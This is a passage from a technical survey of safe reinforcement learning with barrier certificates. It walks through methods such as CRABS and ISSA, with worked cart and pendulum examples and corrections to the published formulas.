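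They then added the layer to an ordinary tracking policy that had trained without it. This combination was safe in every episode, as expected from the theorem, but training with the layer lowered the position error by 45%. So the layer provides safety even when it is added after training, though much of the performance comes from training through it. Both ablations used a single trained policy, so they don't show how much the effect varies between seeds.

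### Computing time

On one V100 graphics card, the recovery policy took 14 minutes to train for the unicycle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. The task policies took 4.35 and 12.75 hours, respectively. After training, each decision, including the simulated recovery and the quadratic program, took 0.34 of the available 50 milliseconds on the unicycle and 0.62 of the available 20 milliseconds on the quadrotor.

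In a further test, Yun and colleagues kept the ceiling and added walls one metre to either side of the loop's centre. The quadratic program grew from 110 inequalities to 312, but task training took only 12.8% longer and each decision 31.9% longer. All 10,000 test episodes were safe, with a position error of 0.74 metres.

The number of state variables $n$ mainly affects the calculation of how the simulated recovery depends on its starting state, which takes on the order of $Nn^3$ operations for $N$ simulated steps. With $n = 10$ and $N = 100$, this is about 100,000 operations, compared with $10^{20}$ grid points for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. However, Yun and colleagues tested no system with more than ten state variables, and a walking robot has several times as many.

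### What the designer still has to supply

PS2-RL replaces the search for $h$ with smaller design tasks. The designer has to provide a base region and its controller, both of which depend on the constraints. For the test with walls, Yun and colleagues had to add the horizontal position to the base region's definition, recompute the controller and retrain both policies.

The designer also chooses the horizon. A longer horizon can only enlarge the certified set for a given backup policy, but each extra step adds inequalities to the program. The filter also needs two rate functions, one for the manoeuvre and one for its end. Yun and colleagues used linear functions with constants 4 and 2 on both machines and report no experiments with other values. These constants don't affect the certified set or whether the filter has a solution, so a poor choice is less dangerous than for the high-order barrier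 in the previous section.

Someone must also choose which states to practise recovery from, though a poor choice reduces performance, not safety. For the unicycle, a uniform sample was enough, with a gradual schedule from easy to hard starts. The quadrotor needed four hand-built pools of starting states, including one of states just below the ceiling.

The most demanding requirement is an accurate model of the dynamics. If the model didn't account for worn brakes like those in the previous section, every simulated recovery would look easier than the real one. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the equations of motion. The conditions in the layer would then be approximate, so they propose adding safety margins. They leave this extension, uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware to future work.

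## Learning the barrier together with the policy

The methods in the previous section all start from known equations of motion. CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), which Luo and Ma presented in 2021, learns the dynamics from data, along with the barrier and the policy. The user supplies the safety rule and an initial policy that is safe but earns almost no reward.

Training runs in epochs, and each epoch has four steps:

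1. The agent collects data inside the certified set, with a fallback for risky moments.
2. The program retrains its models of the dynamics on all the data so far.
3. It retrains the barrier to certify the current policy under the new models.
4. It improves the policy, under the constraint that the barrier must still certify it.

New data should make the models more accurate, which should let the barrier certify more states and so give the policy more states in which to find reward. The barrier here is a certificate for one policy, not a control barrier function, so the program has to retrain it whenever the policy changes.

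### Collecting data with a fallback

Before executing an action, CRABS takes the set $\hat T(s,a)$ of next states that its learned models predict and finds the lowest barrier value in it:

$$m(s,a) = \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} h(s').$$

If $m(s,a) \ge 0$, every predicted next state is certified. At each step, the agent draws 100 actions from a noisy version of the current policy and executes one that passes this test. If none passes, it executes the action that the policy would choose without noise. That noise-free policy is the fallback. The barrier is supposed to certify it, so its action should be safe in every certified state, and the induction from the first section then covers the whole trajectory. (The published pseudocode accepts any action with $m \ge -1$. This must be a misprint, because the paper's proof needs 0, and its appendix uses 0.)

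The program only evaluates $h$ at predicted states, so unlike the filters described earlier, it needs neither the derivative of $h$ nor dynamics that are linear in the action. It also doesn't look for the nearest safe action. When the cart is far from the wall, almost any action passes the check. At the edge of the certified set, nearly all of the noisy actions fail, and the fallback brakes the cart.

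An agent that always used the fallback would learn little, since it would only see what the fallback does. Luo and Ma therefore build the exploring policy by adding noise to the fallback. The two policies mostly choose similar actions, and both improve during training. The fallback starts as the user's safe policy, and in each later epoch it is the policy that the previous epoch produced.

### Five models in place of a calibrated one

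The guarantee needs a calibrated dynamics model, whose predicted set always contains the true next state. Luo and Ma call it an open question how to obtain one with theoretical backing, especially when the states in use differ from those in the training data. CRABS approximates one with an *ensemble* of five neural networks, which learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and training batches. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, and CRABS uses only the five means as the predicted set $\hat T(s,a)$.

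Suppose the five models' estimates of the cart's maximum braking deceleration range from 0.85 to 1.15 metres per second squared. The barrier has to hold for all five, so at 2 metres per second it can certify the cart as safe only if the wall is at least 2.35 metres away. If more data narrows the range to between 0.98 and 1.02, the required distance falls to 2.04 metres, close to the true stopping distance of 2 metres. Better models therefore enlarge the certified set even if nothing else changes.

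Five points almost never include the true next state exactly, so the ensemble is not strictly calibrated. In practice, it is enough if $h$ is non-negative at the true next state whenever it is non-negative at all five points. That is plausible where the models' predictions differ from each other by more than they differ from the true next state, but it fails when all five models make the same mistake. If the brakes actually deliver 0.8 metres per second squared and the five estimates lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the barrier can certify a cart that is 2.22 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. The cart needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.67 metres per second. Such an error can easily arise if the agent has only braked gently.

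Luo and Ma rely on the certified set growing slowly, so that the models only have to extrapolate to states near those the agent has visited. They measure the ensemble's uncertainty as the largest distance between two of its predictions for a zero action. On one of their cart-pole tasks, this uncertainty was at first low only around the initial policy's states, and it became low at many more states as the data grew more diverse. However, the models can agree closely on a prediction that is wrong.

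Other researchers have replaced the five points with sets that come with a bound. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) maintains a set of plausible dynamics models and executes only policies that are safe under all of them. To learn quickly, the agent picks one model from the set and plans a visit to informative states as if that model were true. If the visit turns out differently than planned, the agent still gains information. Safety depends on a model class with a known error bound, which ordinary neural networks lack.

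*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) uses data, rather than a prior model, to compute the set of states a robot could reach. If this set overlaps an obstacle, a safety layer adjusts the plan until the overlap is gone. The method respected the safety constraints on four robot motion planning problems. It can be overcautious, and the paper leaves this problem and the amount of data required for future work.

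### A network that meets two requirements by construction

Training a network to satisfy all three requirements for a barrier certificate at once is hard. Luo and Ma therefore choose a form that certifies the start and excludes the forbidden states whatever the network's weights are:

$$h(s) = 1 - \text{softplus}(f(s) - f(s_0)) - B(s), \qquad \text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x).$$

Here $f$ is the output of a neural network, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $B$ is a penalty that the user writes by hand from the safety rule. $B$ should be close to 0 at typical allowed states and above 1 at every forbidden state.

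At $s_0$ the difference $f(s) - f(s_0)$ is zero and the softplus term equals $\ln 2$, so $h(s_0) = 1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.31$ and the start is always certified. At a forbidden state, $1 - B(s)$ is negative and the softplus term is always positive, so $h$ is below $1 - B(s)$ and therefore negative. The user doesn't need to know about irrecoverable states. For the cart, $B$ would depend only on the position, and training would have to find the stopping distance through $f$.

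This version has a single starting state. If episodes can start anywhere in a region, Luo and Ma switch off the softplus term there, which makes $h$ about 1 at all of those states.

The penalty in their appendix does not quite do its job. For a limit $|x| \le x_{\max}$ it reads

$$B(s) = \max\left(0,\; 100\left(\frac{|x|}{x_{\max}} - 1\right)\right).$$

Luo and Ma write that this penalty equals 1 at the boundary, but it equals 0 there and reaches 1 only when $|x|$ is 1% beyond the limit. Within that 1% strip, the form of $h$ allows positive values even though the states are forbidden. In the pendulum tasks, the limit is 1.5 radians, so the strip ends at 1.515. At 1.51 radians the penalty is 0.67, so $h$ could be as high as 0.33. If a cart had to stay within 10 metres of the centre of its track, the barrier could certify positions up to 10 centimetres past that limit.

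A policy could therefore stay in the certified set forever and still break the safety rule by a small margin. This matters most for tasks that reward the agent for going near the limit. Replacing the 1 inside the brackets with 0.99 fixes the problem, because the penalty then reaches 1 exactly at the limit. The certified set loses at most a thin strip of allowed states. The violation counts are still valid, because the simulator checks the safety rule directly, without using $h$.

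### Searching for states that break the barrier

That leaves the third requirement, that every step from a certified state leads to another one. For the current policy $\pi$, CRABS looks for the certified state with the worst outcome and trains the network to improve it:

$$\max_{f}\;\; \min_{s:\, h(s) \ge 0}\; m(s, \pi(s)).$$

If the inner minimum is non-negative, the policy never leaves the certified set under the learned models. The method is called *adversarial training* because one procedure searches for the inputs on which the network does worst, and another adjusts the network on those inputs.

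Let $s^*$ be the worst state. Training can repair the failure by raising $h$ at the bad next state, so that it counts as certified, or by lowering $h$ at $s^*$, so that it no longer does. The update direction for the network's weights $\phi$ combines both:

$$\nabla_\phi\, m(s^*, \pi(s^*)) - \nu\, \nabla_\phi\, h(s^*).$$

The weight $\nu$ is zero if $s^*$ lies inside the certified set. If $s^*$ lies on the set's boundary, $\nu$ is the length of the gradient of $m$ with respect to the state, divided by the length of the gradient of $h$.

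Suppose the network certifies every allowed state of the cart, and the policy is to brake fully. The search finds a state where the cart is right at the wall and moving fast, so its next state is inside the wall. The penalty $B$ keeps $h$ negative inside the wall, so training has to remove the fast cart's state from the certified set. The state one step earlier now leads out of the set, so training removes that one too. If training succeeds, the boundary moves back from the wall until it matches the stopping distance, much as in the sweeps of a Hamilton-Jacobi computation, but without a grid.

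Luo and Ma designed CRABS partly to avoid the grid. It extends a closely related 2018 method by Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, which divided the state space into cells to learn a Lyapunov function for a fixed dynamics model and handled problems with two state variables. CRABS also concentrates on states near the trajectories of its current and past policies, so the network doesn't use capacity on regions the agent has no reason to visit.

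Finding $s^*$ is a hard optimisation problem with many local optima. CRABS maintains 10,000 candidate states and moves them with the *Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (MALA). Each candidate takes a small step towards worse outcomes, plus some random noise, and MALA accepts or rejects the step by a probabilistic rule. Candidates outside the certified set receive a penalty of 1,000, and the program pushes them back in. (The pseudocode prints the wrong condition for this penalty, which would apply it to candidates inside the set.) The noise keeps the candidates apart, whereas plain gradient descent would drive many of them to the same optimum. Since $h$ changes little in one training step, the old candidates are good starting points for the next search.

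A search can check 10,000 candidate states and still miss a narrow region of bad ones, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states instead, so a loss of zero proves that there are no bad states, but the method needs known dynamics.

### Keeping the certified set large

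A barrier that certifies only the states along one trajectory can meet all three requirements, but the agent would learn nothing new inside it. CRABS therefore adds a term to the training loss that compares the new barrier with $\hat h$, the one from the previous epoch:

$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\max(0,\; \hat h(s) - h(s))\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.001.$$

The term is positive wherever $h$ has fallen below its old value. If the term is zero at every state, the new certified set contains the old one. The term's weight is small so that the third requirement takes precedence when the two conflict, as they should when new data show that a previously certified state was dangerous.

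Luo and Ma introduce the term to make the certified set large and growing. By itself, the term only discourages the set from shrinking, because it doesn't favor raising the barrier above $\hat h$. Growth has to come from other sources, mainly more accurate models and policies that recover from more states, and the term then preserves it. In plots of the cart-pole task *Move* after 0, 5, 10 and 15 epochs, the certified region expands and the policy moves further left, as the task requires.

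### Updating the policy under the barrier

CRABS maximizes reward with a modified version of soft actor-critic (SAC), the off-policy algorithm from the previous section. SAC trains a second network to estimate the total future reward of each action. If an action fails the barrier test, CRABS replaces that estimate with a large negative number that becomes more negative as $m$ falls. The exploring policy learns to avoid actions that would fail the test, so CRABS uses the fallback less often.

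A further step targets safety directly by using MALA to find certified states where the policy's noise-free action leads out of the certified set. Gradient descent then changes the policy to raise $m$ at those states. Luo and Ma regard this step as what keeps the policy certified, and the changes to SAC as mostly a technical convenience.

Each epoch contains 2,000 policy updates. The algorithm does not check after any of them that the barrier certifies the new policy at every state, and it executes the fallback's action during data collection without testing it. Any error that the adversarial training misses is therefore discovered only when the agent acts.

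### Four tasks with the reward near the limit

Luo and Ma tested CRABS in simulation on a pendulum with a motor at its pivot and on a cart that balances a pole. The pendulum has two state variables and the cart-pole has four.

| Task | Machine | Safety rule | Reward is highest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Pendulum | Angle within 1.5 radians of vertical | the pendulum is vertical |
| Tilt | Pendulum | Same | it leans at 0.41 radians |
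| Move | Cart-pole | Angle within 0.2 radians, cart within 0.9 of the centre | the cart is far from the centre |
| Swing | Cart-pole | Angle within 1.5 radians, cart within 0.9 of the centre | the pole leans as far as possible |

In every task except Upright, the reward encourages the agent to move towards unsafe states. The target angle in Tilt, 0.41 radians, is the steepest at which the motor can hold the pendulum, so an agent that overshoots slightly may lose control of it. A violation ends the episode and subtracts 30 points from the reward.

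The baselines were SAC, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), Recovery RL and SQRL. Recovery RL trains a separate policy that takes over when a learned estimate of risk gets too high, and SQRL trains a safety estimate before learning the task. SAC and CPO started from a safe policy. Recovery RL and SQRL instead received 40,000 steps of earlier data, half from a random policy and half from the safe initial policy that CRABS used. These data included violations, which the comparison excludes.

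Each algorithm ran four times on each task. CRABS had no recorded violations in any run, while the baselines had many on every task. Luo and Ma say that earlier methods need hundreds of violations to reach a decent reward. SAC, SQRL and Recovery RL had similar numbers of violations on the first three tasks, but on Swing, SAC had the fewest of the three and Recovery RL the most.

CRABS earned a reasonable reward on all four tasks and learned fastest at first, but SAC ended up with the highest reward on Move and Swing. CPO never reached a reasonable reward. Neither Recovery RL nor SQRL produced a good policy for Swing, although Recovery RL's exploring agent reached high rewards after about 400 episodes and had few violations from then on.

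A heavier penalty didn't make SAC competitive on safety. When Luo and Ma raised the penalty from 30 to 100 in tuning runs, SAC still had around 167 violations, and its total reward could stay below 2 even after a million steps.

CRABS is slow for problems of this size. On one RTX 2080 graphics card, a run took about 12 hours on each of the first three tasks and about 60 hours on Swing. In a typical Swing run, learning the barrier took 33 of those hours.

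### One handcrafted barrier

To show why the barrier should be learned, Luo and Ma also ran CRABS with a fixed barrier they had designed by hand. This variant earned little reward and had many violations. They suggest that the adversarial step often interfered with improving the policy, and that the fallback sometimes had no action that would keep the agent in the chosen region.

According to the 2021 NeurIPS version of the paper, the function met the first two requirements but not necessarily the third. The experiment therefore compared a trained barrier with a candidate that had not been proven to be one. Both suggested explanations are consistent with a region that contains irrecoverable states. No policy can stay inside such a region from every state in it, so the adversarial step keeps changing the policy without ever succeeding.

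The pendulum shows how easily a guess goes wrong. In the standard simulator, gravity accelerates a pendulum at angle $\theta$ away from the vertical at a rate of $15\sin\theta$, and the motor can counter this with at most 6. The two balance at $\sin\theta = 0.4$, which gives the 0.41 radians used in the Tilt task. A pendulum at rest at 1 radian is allowed, but it will fall whatever the motor does. It can recover from that angle only if it is already swinging back at 2.06 radians per second or more. So a region that limits only the angle and extends beyond 0.41 radians is never forward invariant.

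That figure comes from a single integral, so an engineer who knows the equations could derive a good barrier for the pendulum by hand, or compute one on a small grid. The experiment doesn't test this, but it supports Luo and Ma's modest claim that drawing a safe region by hand is not trivial. It provides little evidence about how CRABS would compare with a barrier that a control engineer derived and checked, or with one recomputed from the learned models in each epoch.

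### What CRABS had before training began

To get the initial policy, Luo and Ma ran ordinary SAC training for 100,000 steps, checked the policy every 10,000 steps, and picked the first one that was safe. That is 500 full episodes of the pendulum or 100 of the cart-pole. The agent had no protection in this phase, and the results don't count its violations. For a real machine, this phase would have to run in a simulator, or an engineer would have to supply a safe controller instead.

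How hard it is to find a safe policy depends on the machine. A cart can stay safe by standing still, but a pole needs a working balance controller. Checking a policy was also easier than it would be on hardware, because the starting state and the dynamics were deterministic. One trial was enough to show whether a noise-free policy was safe for the length of an episode.

On Move and Swing, the dynamics models were also pretrained. Luo and Ma trained them for 20,000 steps on 500 safe trajectories, which they generated by adding various amounts of noise to the initial policy. A cart-pole episode can last 1,000 timesteps, so these trajectories may have contained up to 500,000 timesteps. This pretraining fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which describes a setting with no prior knowledge of the dynamics and no additional offline data.

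The user still designs the penalty $B$ and the settings of the search by hand, but doesn't have to work out which states are irrecoverable. In exchange, the user needs a safe policy to start with.

The paper does not formally guarantee safety. Its abstract makes the guarantee conditional on calibrated models, and in a March 2022 revision Luo and Ma added the word "empirically" to their stated aim of achieving zero violations. They also added a footnote saying that an end-to-end formal guarantee is not their goal, because both the search for the worst state and the uncertainty estimates of neural networks lack worst-case guarantees.

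### Beyond four state variables

Luo and Ma deliberately kept the tasks small. In a large system, a violation could result from inaccurate models or from a failure of the barrier method despite good models, and they wanted to study the second problem separately. They had also found that models of larger systems need far more data to predict long trajectories. Even on states like those in the training data, their models became less accurate and less well calibrated as the number of variables grew. Luo and Ma suspect that larger systems will require better models or an algorithm that tolerates model errors.

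The adversarial search probably gets harder too. An even grid of 10,000 candidates has ten values per variable with four variables, but only about 2.3 with eleven. MALA doesn't need even coverage because it moves its candidates towards states that violate the barrier's conditions, but with more variables there are more regions it could miss.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a class project, Chen and Flannery tested CRABS on higher-dimensional tasks. They report that the CRABS paper's peer reviewers had mainly criticized the low dimension of its tasks. They used a cart with a double pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, each with 11 observed quantities. SAC easily found a safe initial policy, in fewer steps than on the ordinary cart-pole.

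In the first attempts on both machines, CRABS then made the agent lose its safe behaviour within a few epochs, and the average reward became strongly negative. On the double pendulum, the agent earned a reward for bending the upper pole, and in some trajectories it spun that pole, ran off the track or bent the lower joint past the safety limit. The hopper almost stopped moving. Chen and Flannery think the noisy actions kept taking it out of the certified set, so that it never found a safe way to start jumping.

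They completed only a few full runs with few settings, and say they can't tell whether CRABS works at this size. They suspect the models were not the cause, because the five networks made similar predictions at the joint angles the hopper visited. But they varied only two of the 11 quantities and tested only a zero action, and five networks can make the same wrong prediction. The project mainly shows that a safe initial policy offers no lasting protection in CRABS, because later updates overwrite it.

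### Other ways to combine models, barriers and fallbacks

One alternative is to keep the safe policy fixed. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent switches to a given safe policy whenever its model can't rule out that continuing would be unsafe. While the model is still uncertain, the agent may switch even when its next action is safe, so the paper bounds the probability of switching. A fixed safe policy can't get worse during training, but unlike the fallback policy in CRABS, it can't learn to rescue the agent from new states.

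Other methods do not aim for zero violations. Instead of a barrier, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a learned model to look a short way ahead and penalises predicted violations. The paper shows theoretically that the agent can avoid violations if the penalty is large enough and the model is accurate, but its stated aim is only to minimise them. In experiments, the method compared well with model-free ones on the trade-off between reward and violations.

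*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) is closer to CRABS. It learns a certificate that accounts for model uncertainty and uses a separate policy to shield the agent. On every task, its method, DRPO, had fewer violations over all of training than any baseline. DRPO sometimes earned slightly less reward, which the paper attributes partly to the shield being conservative. The paper also suggests that modelling uncertainty may matter little on a cart-pole, because its dynamics are simple. If so, the cart-pole tasks were a weak test of the CRABS ensemble.

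*BarrierFormer* (2026) also trains a dynamics model, a barrier and a policy together, but uses a transformer. It first pretrains the dynamics model and teaches the policy to imitate recorded trajectories, then trains all the parts on fresh data. The barrier's loss penalises violations of the discrete-time barrier condition along whole predicted trajectories. The dynamics model learns only from observed transitions and not from the barrier's loss, because otherwise training could satisfy the barrier condition by making the model wrongly predict safe futures. CRABS also trains its models separately, but it builds the split between start and forbidden states into the form of $h$. BarrierFormer learns this split from observations labelled safe and unsafe, so it needs examples of unsafe states.

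A jointly trained barrier may be invalid, so some researchers add a program that monitors it during operation. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) records cases where a trained policy breaks the safety rule or the barrier condition, adds them to the training data and retrains both networks. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a monitor that tracks changes in the barrier's value and intervenes when they indicate a possible violation. The barrier condition can be broken without a crash, so a monitor can often catch a faulty barrier while the machine is still in an allowed state.

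*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) freezes the policy at some point in training and uses barrier certificates to bound, with a stated confidence, the probability that a trajectory violates the safety constraints. It then uses the difference between the regions for the upper and lower bounds to make the policy more robust.

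For machines with many more variables, researchers have mostly let the agent fail in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a barrier-like function for simulated four-legged robots by labelling each state by whether the robot failed within a set number of steps. Failures become rare as the policy improves, so the method stores old failures separately and keeps training on them. The robots failed less often under pushes, noisy actions and rough terrain, but learning this required many earlier failures, which CRABS is designed to avoid.

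## Learning a barrier from queries, demonstrations or value functions

CRABS learns a model of the dynamics and searches it for states that violate the barrier condition. Other methods learn a barrier from simulator queries, the agent's recorded transitions, a trained value function or expert demonstrations. They differ in what the user has to supply and in how many violations the agent commits before the barrier works.

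| Source of the barrier | What the user supplies | Violations while learning | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a simulator | The form of $h$, speed and acceleration limits | None in simulated tests | Forward invariance, if the simulator is exact and obstacles are far apart |
| Recorded transitions, neural network | The forbidden states | Not ruled out | None |
| Recorded transitions, kernel method | The forbidden states, a kernel, a time horizon | 24 to 105,113 per task | A bound on the probability of a violation |
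| A value function | The forbidden states | Many, or no new ones with old data | A valid barrier, if the value error is small at every state |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of an expert | Reduced, not eliminated | None |

### Tuning a barrier by querying a simulator

*Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) presented the *implicit safe set algorithm* (ISSA), which uses a black-box simulator instead of equations of motion. The simulator is a program that returns the next state for any state and action. The first version of ISSA assumed nearly continuous control. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) extended it to longer time steps.

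Their barrier has a fixed form with a few free parameters, which they call a *safety index*. With the sign flipped to match the convention used here, it reads

$$h(s) = \min_i \left( d_i^{\,n} - d_{\min}^{\,n} + k\,\dot d_i - \sigma \right),$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to obstacle $i$, $\dot d_i$ is its rate of change, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance that the safety rule allows. The parameters $n$, $k$ and $\sigma$ are positive. A larger $k$ makes $h$ fall further when the robot approaches fast, and $\sigma$ is a fixed margin. The certified set consists of the allowed states with $h \ge 0$. It has to exclude forbidden states explicitly, because $h$ can also be positive inside an obstacle if the robot is moving out quickly.

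For the cart with $n = 1$ and no margin, $h = p + kv$, which is $k$ times the linear high-order barrier with $\gamma_1 = 1/k$. So ISSA keeps a form that engineers already used and automates the remaining steps of choosing valid parameters and finding safe actions.

The rule for the parameters comes from the worst case, a robot heading straight for an obstacle at its top speed $v_{\max}$. Only braking helps then, so $h$ changes at the rate $k\,a_{\text{brake}} - n\,d^{\,n-1} v_{\max}$, where $a_{\text{brake}}$ is the braking strength. For $n \ge 1$, braking has the most to make up for at the largest distance where the filter must act, which is where $h = 0$. Substituting that distance gives

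$$\frac{n\,(\sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} + k\,v_{\max})^{(n-1)/n}}{k} \;\le\; \frac{a_{\text{brake}}}{v_{\max}}.$$

If the cart's top speed is 2 metres per second and $n = 1$, the rule requires $k \ge 2$. The cart then has to stay at least 4 metres from the wall at top speed, which is twice its stopping distance, and at least 2 metres away at 1 metre per second, which is four times its stopping distance. Setting $n = 1/2$, $k = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $\sigma = 0$ would certify exactly the states in which the cart is at least its stopping distance from the wall, but the rule's proof only holds for $n \ge 1$.

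For longer time steps, Zhao and colleagues fix $n = 1$ and make $\sigma$ larger than the distance the robot can close in one step. They also require

$$\frac{\eta_0/\Delta t + v_{\max}}{k} \le a_{\min},$$

where $a_{\min}$ is the smaller of the braking and acceleration limits, and $\eta_0$ sets how much $h$ must rise per step when the robot starts outside the certified set. (The printed rule leaves out the division by $k$, but the proof includes it.)

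The proofs assume that the robot and the obstacles are circles in a plane and that the dynamics are deterministic. The robot must be able to produce any combination of relative acceleration and turning rate within its limits, and at most one obstacle may be critical at a time. This last assumption excludes a robot squeezing between two pillars, where constraints are most likely to conflict, although Zhao and colleagues call the assumptions easy to meet in practice. If an obstacle moves, its acceleration is also part of the relative acceleration, and the robot can't control that.

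### Finding a safe action without a formula

The filter needs an action close to the proposed one that satisfies

$$h(s') \ge \min\{h(s) + \eta,\; 0\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\eta \ge 0$ is the required rise outside the certified set. From a certified state, this only requires the next state to be certified too. The simulator can check any single action, but the filter has no formula for the set of safe actions and can't use a quadratic program.

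ISSA therefore searches outwards from the proposed action in several random directions. In each direction, it doubles the step length until it finds a safe action or exceeds the machine's limits. If it finds a safe action, it repeatedly halves the interval between that action and the last unsafe one to locate the boundary. It then executes the boundary point nearest to the proposed action.

Suppose the cart is at $(2, -1)$ with $k = 2$, no margin and steps of 0.1 seconds. Then $h = 0$, and an acceleration $a$ leads to a next value of $0.205a - 0.1$, so the cart has to brake at about 0.49 or more. If the policy proposes to coast, a search with a first step of 0.1 tries accelerations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The third is safe, so the search narrows the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 until it arrives near 0.49. (The cart could stop within half a metre here, so the intervention is two metres' worth of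 caution for half a metre of need.)

If every direction fails, the algorithm tests a grid of actions, making the grid finer until it finds a safe action, and then searches the line between that action and the proposed one. Zhao and colleagues prove that the search ends after finitely many queries if the set of safe actions contains a small box. The action it returns may not be the safe action closest to the proposed one.

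Simulation takes nearly all of the computing time. On one task, searching in three directions instead of ten took 30% of the time but gave only 74% of the reward, presumably because the corrections were larger than necessary.

### Results with an exact simulator

Zhao and colleagues tested ISSA on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal or pushes a box to it. The robot must avoid either hazards, which are marked areas it can physically enter, or solid pillars. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard on-policy method, as the learning algorithm. They compared ISSA with PPO alone, a Lagrangian version of PPO, CPO, and PPO with a safety layer that uses a learned linear model of the cost.

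The table covers four of the eight tasks. All figures are relative to plain PPO, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | Lagrangian: training cost | CPO: training cost | Safety layer: training cost | ISSA: training cost | ISSA: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 small hazard | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Goal, 4 large hazards | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Goal, 4 large pillars | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.97 |
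| Push, 4 large hazards | 0.75 | 0.39 | 1.21 | 0 | 0.73 |

ISSA had zero safety cost throughout training on all eight tasks. Its reward averaged 95% of that of the three safety-oriented baselines, with a standard deviation of 9%. The Lagrangian method and CPO exceeded their cost limit of zero, and with a single small hazard they were hardly safer than plain PPO.

To examine why the form of $h$ matters, Zhao and colleagues also tested the available actions at a random unsafe state. No action improved $h$ when it was the plain distance to the obstacle, but some did when it was the safety index, and a larger $k$ made the set of suitable actions bigger. A larger $k$ also lowered the reward, so the best choice is the smallest $k$ that leaves a safe action at every state.

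A robot that starts inside a hazard can drive out, so a filter can also help it recover. Zhao and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the certified set in finite time when $\eta > 0$. An extra rule forces it to speed up or turn when it would otherwise circle the obstacle at a constant distance. In 20 trials per task from the same unsafe state, the robot returned to the safe region within 100 steps.

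The main weakness of the evidence is that the simulator was exact. The algorithm tried each action in the same physics engine that ran the task, then restored the earlier state. The method is "model-free" only in the sense that nobody writes down the equations. A simulator of a real robot would contain errors, and these experiments don't show how large an error the filter could tolerate. Cheng and colleagues' pendulum filter was tested under harder conditions, because its model was inaccurate.

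*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) replaces the simulator with a Gaussian process fitted to data. It keeps the search for safe actions and uses sampled states to choose the index's parameters. Under its theorem, a certified state leads to another certified state with probability $1-\delta$. This probability applies to only one step, so the probability of staying certified for a whole run can be much lower, as with Cheng and colleagues' confidence intervals.

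### Training a neural barrier on recorded transitions

*Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* (2023) uses neither a simulator to query nor a dynamics model. The agent acts, records its transitions, and trains a neural network on those records to reduce violations of the barrier's requirements. The user has to specify which states are forbidden.

The paper's main change is to extend the invariance condition from one step to several. Applying the one-step condition $h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t)$ repeatedly shows what such an extension can look like:

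$$h(s_{t+m}) \ge (1-\gamma)^m\, h(s_t).$$

A training loss can penalise recorded trajectories that break a condition of this kind, and it helps to cover several steps at once. For example, with steps of 0.1 seconds and full braking, the cart at $(1, -2)$ hits the wall on the sixth step. A one-step loss has to carry information about the crash back through the network's own estimates at the five intermediate states, and those estimates are wrong early in training. A six-step loss compares the starting state with the crash directly.

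Longer spans increase variance because the outcome depends on more of the policy's random actions, while shorter spans increase bias. The paper presents the multi-step loss as a way to balance the two.

Without a model, the program also can't calculate how a changed action would change the next state, which complicates the policy update. The paper instead uses *importance sampling*, which reweights recorded transitions by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to take the recorded action. If the new policy is twice as likely to brake in some state, recorded braking in that state counts double.

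The method achieved near-zero violations and high reward on classic control problems, robot collision avoidance and autonomous driving. The learned barriers also identified the feasible region on several tasks. However, the method does not rule out violations, and the network can learn which states are dangerous only from transitions that approach or enter them. Good results on sampled states also prove nothing about the states between them, as with the search in CRABS. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) acknowledges this limit for its own barrier loss.

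Ju and colleagues label states by whether a four-legged robot failed within a set number of steps. An unsafe label counts for more the sooner the failure came, because a later failure is weaker evidence that failure was already unavoidable from the earlier state. A second loss term penalises safe transitions along which $h$ falls faster than the discrete-time barrier condition allows. They found that a longer horizon catches more delayed failures but is harder to train and can make the filter too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

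### Bounding the probability of a violation with kernels

When the dynamics are random, a policy may not be able to avoid violations with certainty. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a bound on their probability instead. Their function $B$ is non-negative and low at safe states, the reverse of $h$. For a fixed policy it has to satisfy three conditions:

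1. $B(s_0) \le \eta$ at the starting state.
2. $B(s) \ge \nu$ at every forbidden state, with $\nu > \eta$.
3. From every state, the expected value of $B$ rises by at most $c$ in one step.

A theorem by Harold Kushner from 1967 then gives

$$P(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}.$$

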